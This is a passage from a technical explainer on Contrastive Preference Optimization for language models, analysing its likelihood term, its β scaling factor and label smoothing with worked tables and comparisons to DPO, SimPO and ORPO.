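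Training could not satisfy the constraint. If π_w puts all its probability on the recorded translation, the divergence on pair A is 40 at the start of training. To bring it below a small δ, the policy would have to give nearly all its probability to one translation of each sentence. In a constrained problem, the bound determines λ. Xu and colleagues instead fix λ and leave the bound unspecified, so the term is in effect an ordinary penalty with a chosen weight.

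This KL divergence penalises different behaviour from the one behind DPO, so it does not replace it. DPO's penalty, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own answers and is large when the policy generates answers that are improbable under the reference model. CPO's averages over the preferred data and is large when the policy assigns those answers little probability. Other answers lose probability only because the total is fixed at 1. The policy can move far from its starting checkpoint without penalty, provided that the preferred answers become more likely.

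The likelihood term removes one of the problems in Fisch and colleagues' idealised case, where a policy that favours answers outside the data can minimise the DPO loss. Under CPO, such a policy has a very large likelihood term. The CPO loss in this case reaches its minimum when the preferred answer has probability 1 and the dispreferred answer has probability 0, so the gap is still infinite and the overconfidence remains.

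### Tests with and without the term

Xu and colleagues trained the same starting model with several combinations of the terms. The table gives average scores from KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two 10-billion-parameter models that rate translations without a human reference translation.

| Training | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
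| None (starting model) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Likelihood term alone | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

Most of CPO's advantage over DPO comes from the likelihood term, on both KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. For translation out of English, adding the term to DPO raises KIWI-XXL by 2.67 points, and removing the reference model adds another 1.00, so the term accounts for 73% of the difference. The 1.00-point gain is again below Xu and colleagues' 1.24-point threshold.

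Training on the likelihood term alone, which is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations, does not match CPO's gains. For translation into English, it gives 1.66 points of CPO's 2.37-point XCOMET gain over the starting model. For translation out of English, it slightly lowers both XCOMET and KIWI-XXL. DPO alone also lowers both scores, but combining the two raises KIWI-XXL by 2.08 points over the starting model.

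A separate component test by Xu and colleagues supports this. They trained with the preference term alone, the likelihood term alone and both together, and dropping either term reduced performance. They also kept the preferred translations but replaced the dispreferred ones with damaged copies, made by randomly deleting and swapping words. This left the likelihood term unchanged, but the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. So the preference term contributes much more when the dispreferred translation is realistic than when its faults are artificial.

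These results are consistent with the theory of likelihood displacement but do not confirm it, because they measure translation quality, not the probability of the preferred translations. DPO may also have been at a disadvantage because Xu and colleagues used the default β of 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan found in chat experiments that DPO can do noticeably better with a smaller value, so a tuned DPO baseline might have gained less from the likelihood term.

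### The worst-case argument for the term

Another justification concerns over-optimisation, in which a policy moves towards answers that a learned reward overrates because the data contain little evidence about them. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) addresses it by choosing the policy that does best against the least favourable plausible reward. The policy maximises, and an adversary who picks the reward function r minimises,

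η × average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y_0) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)] + L_D(r).

Here y is an answer from the policy, y_0 is one from a fixed baseline policy, and η is a positive weight. L_D(r) is the loss of the reward function r on the preference data, so it is small when r fits the labels well. The adversary looks for a reward that fits the labels but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline. It can lower the reward of an answer absent from the data without worsening the fit, so training steers the policy away from such answers.

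This turns into a likelihood term in a few steps, if the order of the maximum and the minimum can be exchanged. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then π_r from the derivation of DPO, and the most it can achieve on reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). By DPO's formula for rewards, the baseline answer's reward contains the same β log Z(x), so the two cancel. With the policy in training in place of π_r, what remains, up to a constant, is

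L_DPO − ηβ × average of log π_θ(y_0|x).

If the baseline answers are the preferred ones, the second part is CPO's likelihood term weighted by ηβ. The paper's subtitle calls the supervised fine-tuning loss an implicit adversarial regulariser in this sense.

With a uniform reference, the same algebra gives CPO itself, and a weight of 1 with β = 0.1 corresponds to η = 10. This makes the likelihood term seem less improvised, but it does not establish that CPO avoids over-optimisation. The KL penalty no longer favours fluent text when the reference is uniform, so avoiding over-optimisation depends more on the adversary's pessimism.

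Razin and colleagues list several other methods that add a supervised fine-tuning term to a preference loss, including those proposed by Pal, Pang, Gui and their respective co-authors. When the term is added to DPO, the reference model and the preferred answers both keep the policy close to them. CPO relies on the preferred answers alone, so it depends more on their quality. Xu and colleagues object that supervised fine-tuning limits a model to the quality of its data, and this objection also applies to the supervised term in their own loss.

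### The weight in software

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, makes the weight adjustable. According to Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, the documentation page for its implementation, the setting is called cpo_alpha and the default is 1.0:

L = L_prefer + cpo_alpha × L_NLL

The likelihood term is written L_NLL, for negative log-likelihood. Its weight is cpo_alpha, and setting this to 0 leaves only the preference term. Hugging Face recommends 0 for SimPO, which has no likelihood term in its original form, but also supports a hybrid that adds the term to SimPO with a non-zero weight. The documentation describes the hybrid as more stable and better performing, but gives no figures.

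The default has the same value as Xu and colleagues' λ = 1, but it may weight the likelihood term differently. In their equation, log π_θ(y_w|x) is a sum over tokens, so a 40-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 contributes 40 to the loss. If the software averages over tokens instead, the same answer contributes 1. For a 500-token chat answer, the sum is 500 times the average.

The documentation describes the logged value of this term as a "mean", which could be taken over tokens or over answers. It also uses "mean" for the logged rewards, which with the sigmoid loss are probably averages over answers whose token log-probabilities have already been summed. The likelihood term is more likely averaged over tokens, because TRL runs on PyTorch, whose standard cross-entropy function does this by default. The source code of the installed version would settle the question. The same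 question arises for the code that produced Xu and colleagues' scores, because a program may not average in the way the published equation suggests.

If the term is a token average over the whole batch, a developer can roughly recover the published equation by setting cpo_alpha to the average length of the preferred answers, which is about 40 in this example. Leaving it at 1 makes the likelihood term about 40 times weaker than in the published equation. With β = 0.1, the preference term then has more influence than the likelihood term on any pair that the policy does not yet rank clearly.

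## The scaling factor: sharpness of the sigmoid and balance between the terms

Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues had suggested for DPO. In DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model scores better on the penalised objective only if its average reward is more than one unit higher than the reference model's.

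CPO has no reference model, so there is no such distance to put a price on. In its loss, β determines how quickly the sigmoid flattens as the log-probability gap widens, and how strongly the preference term pulls compared with the likelihood term. (For the preference term alone, β is also the weight of the entropy bonus that Liu and colleagues derived, but that bonus doesn't involve the starting checkpoint either.)

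Hugging Face's documentation for CPO still describes β as controlling deviation from the reference model, with higher values giving less deviation. That description fits DPO but is only partly true for CPO, as pairs A and B show. The table extends the earlier comparison to other values of β, showing how far the gap must widen before a pair's weight falls to 0.119.

| β | DPO, any pair | CPO, pair A (gap 20) | CPO, pair B (gap −20) |
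|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 180 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 24 |

A higher β reduces the movement in every column. In DPO the movement shrinks towards zero, so a large enough β holds the policy at the reference model. In CPO, however, pair B's gap must widen by 20 just to make the two answers equally probable, whatever the value of β.

Measurements on related losses are consistent with this. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight preference losses under one procedure and measured each policy's KL divergence from a reference model. For losses that compare the odds of answers and use no reference model, a high β did not bring this divergence close to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the missing constraint from a reference model, and add that β still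 limits the size of updates indirectly.

### The pull on each pair

The derivative of the preference term with respect to the gap is

dL_prefer/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ).

For each pair, the gradient of the preference term with respect to Δ has size βσ(−βΔ), which is the gradient weight from the earlier tables multiplied by β.

| Pair | Gap Δ | Pull at β = 0.01 | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
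| A | 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0119 | 0.00002 |
| B | −20 | 0.0055 | 0.088 | 0.50 |
| C | 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

The three pairs count almost equally at β = 0.01, but only B counts at β = 0.5. For two pairs with gaps g and −g, the ratio of the pulls is exactly exp(βg). For B and A, that ratio is 1.2 at β = 0.01, 7.4 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5.

β multiplies the margin Δ before it enters the sigmoid. With a small β, every scaled margin is near zero, where the sigmoid's slope hardly varies, so each pair gets a weight of about one half. With a large β, most scaled margins are far from zero, so correctly ranked pairs get weights near zero and misranked pairs get weights near one. As β tends to infinity, the loss divided by β becomes max(0, −Δ), which is zero for correctly ranked pairs and increases linearly as Δ becomes more negative. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the same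 two regimes for ORPO, a preference loss based on odds ratios. When β is near zero, training keeps widening the odds aggressively on every pair. As β grows, the updates shrink once the model ranks a pair well.

For a misranked pair, the pull always grows with β. For a correctly ranked pair, the pull rises and then falls as β increases, peaking at about β = 1.28/Δ. Pair A's pull peaks at β = 0.064, so it is weaker at both 0.01 and 0.5 than at 0.1.

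In DPO, all pairs have the same weight at the first step, whatever the value of β. In CPO, β affects their relative weights from the start, so a large β relies on the labels being right wherever the starting model disagrees with them.

Comparisons across the table's columns need caution because most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant therefore hardly changes the steps. For DPO, or for the preference term alone, the factor β in front of σ(−βΔ) mostly cancels, leaving the relative weight of the pairs. This may be why Liu and colleagues could train on the preference term alone with β = 100 without the updates exploding. In CPO the factor does not cancel, because the likelihood term's coefficient does not depend on β.

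### Balance with the likelihood term

Differentiating the full CPO loss with respect to the two log-probabilities gives the force on each answer:

push up on log π_θ(y_w|x): w + βσ(−βΔ)

push down on log π_θ(y_l|x): βσ(−βΔ)

Here w is the coefficient of the summed log-probability in the likelihood term. It equals 1 in the published equation. If the software instead averages the term over a 30-token answer, w is 1/30, or about 0.033. The two versions compare as follows at β = 0.1:

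| Likelihood term | Pair | Push up on y_w | Push down on y_l | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | A | 1.012 | 0.012 | 85 |
| Summed | B | 1.088 | 0.088 | 12 |
| Averaged over 30 tokens | A | 0.045 | 0.012 | 3.8 |
| Averaged over 30 tokens | B | 0.121 | 0.088 | 1.4 |

Since σ never exceeds 1, the push down is at most 0.1 when β = 0.1. With the summed likelihood term, the push up is always at least 1, so the published loss is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, with a small correction that depends on the dispreferred ones. On pair B, the likelihood term supplies 92% of the upward push.

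Averaging reverses the balance on that pair. The likelihood term now supplies only 27% of the push up, and the preference term supplies the rest. On pair A the likelihood term still leads, because the sigmoid has already reduced the preference term's pull. In general, the preference term's pull exceeds w only if β is greater than w and the gap satisfies

Δ < log(β/w − 1)/β.

For β = 0.1 and w = 1/30, the preference term outweighs the likelihood term only on pairs with a gap below 6.9. With w = 1, it does not outweigh the likelihood term on any pair for any β up to 1.

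The upward push on the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the downward push on the rejected answer's by w, whatever the value of β. This difference matters most when the two answers begin with the same words, as two translations of one sentence often do. On those shared words, the preference term's upward and downward pushes cancel exactly, leaving only w. At the default weight, the averaged version therefore protects the preferred answer's probability much less than one would expect from the equation.

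Xu and colleagues' results suggest that their code may have averaged the likelihood term. Adding the preference term to the likelihood term raised their KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English by 3.3 points. That is a large gain from a term whose coefficient is at most a tenth of the likelihood term's, and averaging the likelihood term would make it easier to explain. This evidence is weak, because the log-likelihood of tokens with probabilities already near 1 has almost no gradient left. For those tokens, a coefficient of 1 can have little effect, while slight downward pressure on the probability of a less certain token can have more.

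### Summed and length-averaged log-probabilities

A value of β is meaningful only together with the unit of the gap. CPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. SimPO averages them, and also subtracts a target margin γ before applying the sigmoid:

z = β[log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l|] − γ,

where |y| is the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 for it, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5. The software default for CPO is 0.1.

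Suppose both answers in pair A have 50 tokens, so the summed gap of 20 becomes an averaged gap of 0.4. Ignoring γ, the margins and weights are as follows.

| β | Summed: margin | Summed: weight | Averaged: margin | Averaged: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.04 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.8 | 0.310 |

Using SimPO's β in a summed loss makes the sigmoid almost a step function, and using CPO's β in an averaged loss makes it almost flat. If both answers have n tokens, an averaged loss needs a β n times as large to give the same margin. By this rule, CPO's 0.1 is equivalent to SimPO's 2.0 to 2.5 for answers of 20 to 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. For 400-token chat answers, a summed β of 0.1 corresponds to an averaged β of 40, which is 16 to 20 times what Meng and colleagues recommend.

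No single conversion works for a dataset of mixed lengths. If the preferred answer leads by 0.4 per token, a pair of 20-token answers has a summed gap of 8 and a pair of 400-token answers has a gap of 160. At β = 0.1, the margins are 0.8 and 16, so the short pair still contributes to training but the long pair has almost no effect.

The mistake is easy to make because Hugging Face's CPO trainer also runs SimPO and has one β for both. Its instructions for switching to SimPO are to change the loss type, set cpo_alpha to 0 and choose γ. They do not include β, so a user who follows only these steps trains SimPO with β = 0.1. With the default γ of 0.5, the well-ranked pair A and the badly ranked pair B would then get nearly equal weights, 0.61 and 0.63. At β = 2 the weights would be 0.43 and 0.79.

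*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) is a more extreme case. It sets β to 0.01 for every baseline that has a β, whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens, and fixes γ at 10 for SimPO and CPO. The loss it labels CPO is a length-averaged variant with a margin. By the printed formulas, the average log-probability per token would have to differ by 1,000 between the two answers before a pair's weight fell to one half, so every pair effectively keeps a weight of 1 throughout training. If the code matches the formulas, these baselines are weak evidence of how SimPO or CPO performs at sensible settings. The paper's CPO variant also multiplies the likelihood term by β, so changing β alters the sharpness of the sigmoid but not the relative coefficients of the two terms.

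The name "beta" can also mislead, because it does not always refer to the same quantity. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that some codebases use it for the weight of the whole preference term rather than the number inside the sigmoid. In Hugging Face's CPO trainer, β is the reciprocal of a margin when the hinge loss is selected.

### Measured sweeps

Xu and colleagues report results for β = 0.1 only. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the values of β for CPO, with the likelihood weight fixed at 1.0. One search found no scores for the complete CPO loss at each value of β, but such scores may exist.

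Changing β from 0.01 to 0.1 could shift the balance between the terms considerably. If the likelihood term is averaged over 30 tokens, it has the stronger pull on every pair at β = 0.01. The preference term has the stronger pull where the gap is below −14 at β = 0.05, and where it is below 7 at β = 0.1. A sweep over β alone therefore changes both the sharpness of the sigmoid and the balance of the terms, so it would be unclear which change led to a better score. Scaling cpo_alpha in proportion to β would keep the ratio of the coefficients fixed and isolate the effect of sharpness.

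The β of 100 that worked best for Liu and colleagues with the preference term alone cannot simply be reused in CPO. CPO adds a summed likelihood term with a coefficient of 1, and a β of 100 would weight the preference gradient on a misranked pair by up to 100, making the likelihood term negligible on that pair.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a much broader sweep, though CPO was not among their eight losses. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, chat on UltraFeedback and step-by-step mathematics. SimPO and ORPO, which both use length-averaged probabilities, are the closest to CPO because they compare two answers without a reference model. The table gives the best β for these two losses and, for contrast, DPO.

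| Task and model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | SimPO's β ÷ DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 333 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 400 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.001 | 200 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 | 400 |

The default β of 0.1 was best for DPO in only one of the six settings, and the best values for chat were 10 to 33 times smaller. The ratios in the last column, calculated from their results, are about what the conversion by length predicts. They are 10 for short summaries and 100 to 400 for the longer chat and mathematics answers. The match can only be rough, because DPO subtracts the reference model's gap and SimPO subtracts γ. Still, it suggests that a summed loss such as CPO needs a smaller β on chat than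 on single sentences.

No simpler rule for β fits the mathematics results, where SimPO's best β was at least ten times its chat value and ORPO's was at most one-fortieth of its chat value. SimPO's best value, 20, was the highest in the grid, so the true optimum may be higher. The best values alone do not show how sensitive the score is to β.

Other results from the sweep show that performance can depend strongly on β. The original ORPO has no β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. With the learning rate fixed at the value that worked best for that setting, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate on summaries by 7.0 points and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score on the 8-billion-parameter chat model by 3.5 points. For ASFT, another odds-based loss, which scores each answer separately, the gains were 43.4 and 8.3 points.

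Losses also differ in how sensitive they are to the choice of hyperparameters. On the 8-billion-parameter chat model, ORPO's best run scored 28.25 on AlpacaEval 2, but its three best runs averaged 25.67. The drop from best run to average was smaller for SimPO (27.65 to 26.99) and DPO (26.82 to 26.16). ORPO beats DPO on the best run but loses to it on the average of three, so a comparison of preference losses can depend on how thoroughly someone searched the hyperparameters. SimPO's search on this model was narrower than the others, with a single learning rate and γ fixed at half of β.

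The learning rate and β also interact. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted chat quality against the learning rate divided by β, each loss gave a similar curve for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. This makes sense because a higher learning rate moves the policy further in a given number of steps, and a lower β lets each gap widen further before its weight fades. Losses with a reference model were generally more stable as this ratio changed and less prone to a drop in quality, although their peaks were no higher. CPO has no reference model, so a poor choice of β and learning rate may harm it more than DPO. These experiments did not test how far CPO's likelihood term makes up for that.

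### Setting β pair by pair

Some methods adjust β during training to reduce the need to search for a value. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* summarises two that start from DPO. β-DPO, by Wu and colleagues (2024), changes β according to the quality of the preference pairs and filters out outliers so that they don't distort the choice of β. ε-DPO, by Lee and colleagues (2025), sets a separate β for each pair. It checks how the policy's preference for the recorded winner would change if β were slightly higher or lower, then adjusts β within a range set by ε (not the ε used in label smoothing).

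Applying either idea to CPO would also vary the balance between the preference and likelihood terms from pair to pair, so that pairs with a low β received something close to plain supervised fine-tuning. That could be useful for doubtful pairs, where the label may be wrong but the preferred answer is still a decent one to imitate. If the label is wrong and the "preferred" answer is poor, however, the likelihood term would still raise that answer's probability at full strength.

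## Label smoothing: what it does to the loss and the gradient

Label smoothing trains towards a probability of 1 − ε that the recorded preference is right, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. For one pair, the smoothed preference term is

L_smooth = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

The smoothed loss is the ordinary sigmoid loss, weighted by 1 − ε, plus the loss the pair would have with its answers swapped, weighted by ε. At ε = 0 only the ordinary loss remains, and at ε = 0.5 both orders count equally, so the label has no influence. DPO and CPO use the same formula, but the sigmoid's input z is β(Δ − Δ_ref) in DPO and βΔ in CPO. Xu and colleagues do not use smoothing, which software libraries added to CPO as an option.

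### From image classes to preference labels

Label smoothing comes from classification. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) cites Szegedy et al. (2016) and Müller et al. (2019). A classifier normally trains towards a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and smoothing moves a little of that probability to the other classes. Szegedy's version shares ε among all the classes, including the correct one. With two classes, ε = 0.1 in that version gives the correct class a target of 0.95, the same as ε = 0.05 in the formula above.

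Label smoothing applies directly to DPO because DPO's loss is for a two-class problem, predicting which of two answers won. Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, proposed smoothing its labels in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) credit him with the name conservative DPO, or cDPO, in *Provably Robust DPO*.

They also derive the loss from a model of labelling errors. Suppose that an error reverses each label with probability ε, and that σ(z) is the policy's probability that y_w really is the better answer. The probability that the dataset records y_w as the winner is then

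(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z),

and the exact loss for noisy labels is minus the logarithm of this sum. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The smoothed loss is therefore an upper bound on the exact one. The two agree at z = 0 but behave very differently on pairs that the policy ranks against the label.

### A linear penalty on the margin

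Since σ(−z) = e^(−z) σ(z), the loss for the swapped pair is −log σ(−z) = −log σ(z) + z. Substituting this into the smoothed loss gives

L_smooth = −log σ(z) + εz.

The smoothed loss equals the ordinary loss plus εz, where z is the margin. With ε = 0.1, smoothing raises the loss at z = 8 from 0.0003 to 0.80. On a misranked pair, z is negative, so smoothing lowers the loss, from 4.02 to 3.62 at z = −4.

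The ordinary loss keeps falling as z grows, but by less and less, while the charge keeps rising at a constant rate. The two balance where the derivative is zero:

dL_smooth/dz = −σ(−z) + ε = 0, so z = log((1 − ε)/ε).

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9 (about 2.20), where the policy's implied probability that the label is right is 0.9.

| ε | Best margin z | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.01 | Lowest possible loss |
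|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46 | 460 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29 | 294 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 | 220 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 14 | 139 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4 | 41 | 0.673 |

The gap columns give the value of Δ in CPO and the change from Δ_ref in DPO. A small amount of smoothing provides most of the protection, since ε = 0.01 already replaces an infinite target with 4.6. The last column gives the minimum preference loss, which is 0.325 at ε = 0.1. Because this minimum depends on ε, the losses in training logs are not comparable between runs with different values of ε.

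Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, prove the same result for a reward score that they train alongside a language model. Their smoothed loss is convex in the difference between the two rewards, z, and has its minimum at z = log((1 − ε)/ε). The curvature is σ(z)σ(−z), which is positive everywhere and doesn't depend on ε, because smoothing only adds a term linear in z. This convexity doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network.

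Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also use cDPO itself, with ε = 0.25 and β = 0.6, which they describe as limiting the policy's divergence from the reference model to a fixed amount. These settings give a best margin of 1.10, so the gap changes by 1.83 and the odds between the two answers are multiplied by about six. However, the loss sets a fixed target only for the gap. Both answers can lose probability together, as in likelihood displacement, without changing the smoothed loss.

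### Labels that already disagree

Smoothing a single label with ε = 0.1 gives the same best margin as the earlier example in which nine of ten judges preferred y_w (η = 0.9).

If the dataset already contains contradictory judgments, smoothing counts the doubt twice. Huang and colleagues show that the average smoothed loss then has its minimum where the policy's probability for y_w is

η + ε − 2ηε.

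With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.82, and the best margin drops from 2.20 to 1.52. Smoothing is therefore most clearly useful when each pair has one label and the policy is large enough to fit that label individually.

Huang and colleagues justify this bias by looking at the gradient. A single label is a random draw from the judges' opinions, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient that all the judges together would give. With ε = 0 the estimate is right on average but varies with the draw, while with ε = 0.5 it doesn't vary, because it doesn't depend on the label. The expected squared error is smallest between these two values, at ε = 2η(1 − η). For η = 0.9 that is 0.18, nearly twice the share of judges who disagree. If the aim is instead for the estimate to be exactly right as often as possible, the best ε is the smaller of η and 1 − η, here 0.1.

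Neither rule can be used directly, because η is unknown for a pair with one label. Huang and colleagues work around this by grouping pairs according to how confident the policy is, and setting ε in each group to the rate at which the recorded labels contradict the policy's ranking. They tested the method on two chat models of 7 and 15 billion parameters and describe its performance as competitive with ordinary DPO. *DPO-PRO*, which has a related aim, is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, whereas constant smoothing uses the same ε for every pair, however clear the preference.

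A developer could also set ε to an estimate of the dataset's flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40%, which would mean a best margin of 1.39 at the low end and 0.41 at the high end. Because a single ε applies to every pair, even pairs that nobody would dispute would get these low targets.

### A constant shift in the gradient

Chowdhury and colleagues write the gradient weight of cDPO as (1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z), which simplifies to

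σ(−z) − ε.

Smoothing subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight, however well the policy ranks the pair. The table gives the derivative of the loss with respect to z for the three pairs from the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. A negative value means training widens the margin. The last column gives the derivative for the exact noisy-label loss.

| Pair | Margin z | No smoothing | Smoothed | Exact noisy-label loss |
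|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in CPO | 2 | −0.119 | −0.019 | −0.104 |
| B in CPO | −2 | −0.881 | −0.781 | −0.430 |
| C in CPO | 5 | −0.007 | +0.093 | −0.006 |
| Any pair in DPO, first step | 0 | −0.500 | −0.400 | −0.400 |

Smoothing removes 84% of the gradient weight on pair A, which the starting model already ranks correctly, but only 11% on pair B. If B's label is wrong, smoothing hardly protects the policy from it, because smoothing shifts the weight by at most ε and the weight on a badly ranked pair is close to 1. Smoothing limits how much further the policy moves on pairs it has already fitted, including mislabelled ones, but does little to stop it from learning mislabelled pairs in the first place.

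The exact noisy-label loss halves the pull on B, and at z = −10 its derivative is only −0.0004, compared with −0.9 for the smoothed loss. When the policy strongly contradicts a label, the exact loss treats the label as an error and largely stops training on the pair. But its derivative is negative everywhere, so it has no finite best margin. Replacing it with its upper bound, the smoothed loss, gives a finite best margin but removes most of the protection against labels that look wrong.

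Smoothing also makes CPO's preference term more selective. B has about seven times the weight of A without smoothing, and about 41 times with it. In DPO, all pairs have the same weight at the first step, so smoothing only multiplies the first gradient by 0.8, which the Adam optimiser mostly cancels. Smoothing affects DPO later, as margins approach the target. In CPO, it shifts relative weight from the first step towards pairs whose labels contradict the starting model's preference. If many of those labels are wrong, this is the opposite of what a developer would want from a method for handling noise.

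### A target for the raw gap

If training on the preference term alone brings every pair to its best margin for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, DPO adds 22 to each pair's initial gap, while CPO moves every gap to 22 regardless of its initial value.

| Pair | Starting gap | Final gap, DPO | Change, DPO | Final gap, CPO | Change, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 42 | +22 | 22 | +2 |
| B | −20 | 2 | +22 | 22 | +42 |
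| C | 50 | 72 | +22 | 22 | −28 |

On pair C, CPO's smoothed term lowers the preferred answer's probability and raises the other's, although nothing suggests that the label is wrong. This happens because the starting model's confidence was already above the level set by ε. Some of that confidence may be sound, for instance if the dispreferred translation omits half the sentence. DPO's smoothed term can do the same to a pair, but only after training has widened the pair's gap by more than 22.

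Label smoothing adds a penalty of εβΔ to the CPO loss and εβ(Δ − Δ_ref) to the DPO loss. Since Δ_ref is fixed, the two penalties have the same gradient, but the gradients they are added to differ in size. On pair C at the first step, the gradient without smoothing is −0.5 for DPO and −0.007 for CPO's preference term. Adding 0.1 reduces the size of the DPO gradient, giving −0.4, but reverses the sign of the CPO one, giving 0.093.

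CPO's gradient reverses on more pairs as β increases. At β = 0.01 the target gap is 220, and all three pairs start well below it. At β = 0.5 the target is 4.4, and the gradient reverses on A as well as C. Raising β to sharpen the loss without changing ε also lowers this target, and training narrows the gap on any correctly ranked pair above it.

Differences in answer length make this worse for chat. Take two pairs whose answers have 100 and 200 tokens, each token with a log-probability of −1, and suppose that the longer answer is preferred in the first pair and the shorter in the second. The gaps are −100 and 100, so at β = 0.1 the margins are −10 and 10. Without smoothing, the weights are about 1 and 0. With ε = 0.1 they are about 0.9 and −0.1, so both pairs push the model towards the longer answer, even though the shorter one is preferred in the second pair. Smoothing reduces the total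 push towards the preferred answers from 1.0 to 0.8 but leaves the total push towards the longer answers at 1.0. In DPO the two weights are equal at the first step, so the pushes towards longer and shorter answers cancel. Smoothing therefore does not correct the length bias in CPO's preference term, though no experiment appears to have measured this effect.

### When the likelihood term outweighs the pushback

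In the full CPO loss, pair C may not move back at all. The likelihood term keeps raising the preferred answer, which widens the gap. If gradient steps move the two log-probabilities independently, the gap changes at a rate proportional to

2β(σ(−z) − ε) + w,

where w is the likelihood term's coefficient on the summed log-probability, as before. The factor of 2 is there because the preference term acts on both answers and the likelihood term on only one.

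With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, smoothing can narrow the gap at a rate of at most 0.02. In the published equation, the likelihood term has weight w = 1, so its widening effect always outweighs smoothing. If the software averages over a 30-token translation, w is 0.033 and the likelihood term is still stronger, by 0.015 on pair C. For a 400-token chat answer, w is 0.0025, and smoothing narrows the gap until it reaches about 23, where the two effects balance.

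This calculation overstates the likelihood term's effect in translation, where the two answers share much of their wording and raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other. Even so, on sentence-length data, moderate smoothing probably slows the growth of large gaps more often than it reverses that growth. The reversal of correctly ranked pairs is a more realistic concern on long answers.

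Smoothing only the preference term limits the policy's confidence in the comparison, but the likelihood term still pushes it towards full confidence in the preferred answer. In the idealised case where the policy can fit each pair separately, smoothing with ε = 0.1 raises the dispreferred answer's final probability from 0 to e^(−22), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This makes the log-probability gap between the two answers finite, but the preferred answer's probability still goes to practically 1.

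### The likelihood term on a wrong label

Standard label smoothing applies to the comparison between two answers. In CPO, it changes the preference term but not the likelihood term, −log π_θ(y_w|x). When a label is wrong, the likelihood term therefore still trains the policy on the worse answer at full weight.

One way to treat both terms alike is to go back to the errors that motivate smoothing. If the recorded order is right with probability 1 − ε, the natural loss is the average of the whole CPO loss over the two possible orders:

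L_both = (1 − ε) L_CPO(y_w, y_l) + ε L_CPO(y_l, y_w)

With a coefficient of w on both likelihoods, this expands to

L_both = −log σ(βΔ) + εβΔ − w[(1 − ε) log π_θ(y_w|x) + ε log π_θ(y_l|x)].

This loss is derived from the error model and is unpublished and untested. The bracket equals log π_θ(y_w|x) − εΔ, so smoothing the likelihood term adds a second linear penalty, wεΔ, to the one on the preference term. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, the combined penalty is eleven times as strong as the preference-term penalty alone.

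The table shows how each version affects pair B at the first step, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. If B's label is wrong, the push up acts on the worse answer and the push down on the better one. The averaged rows are calculated for answers of 30 tokens.

| Likelihood term | Smoothing | Push up on y_w | Push down on y_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | None | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| Averaged | Preference term only | 0.111 | 0.078 |
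| Averaged | Both terms | 0.108 | 0.075 |
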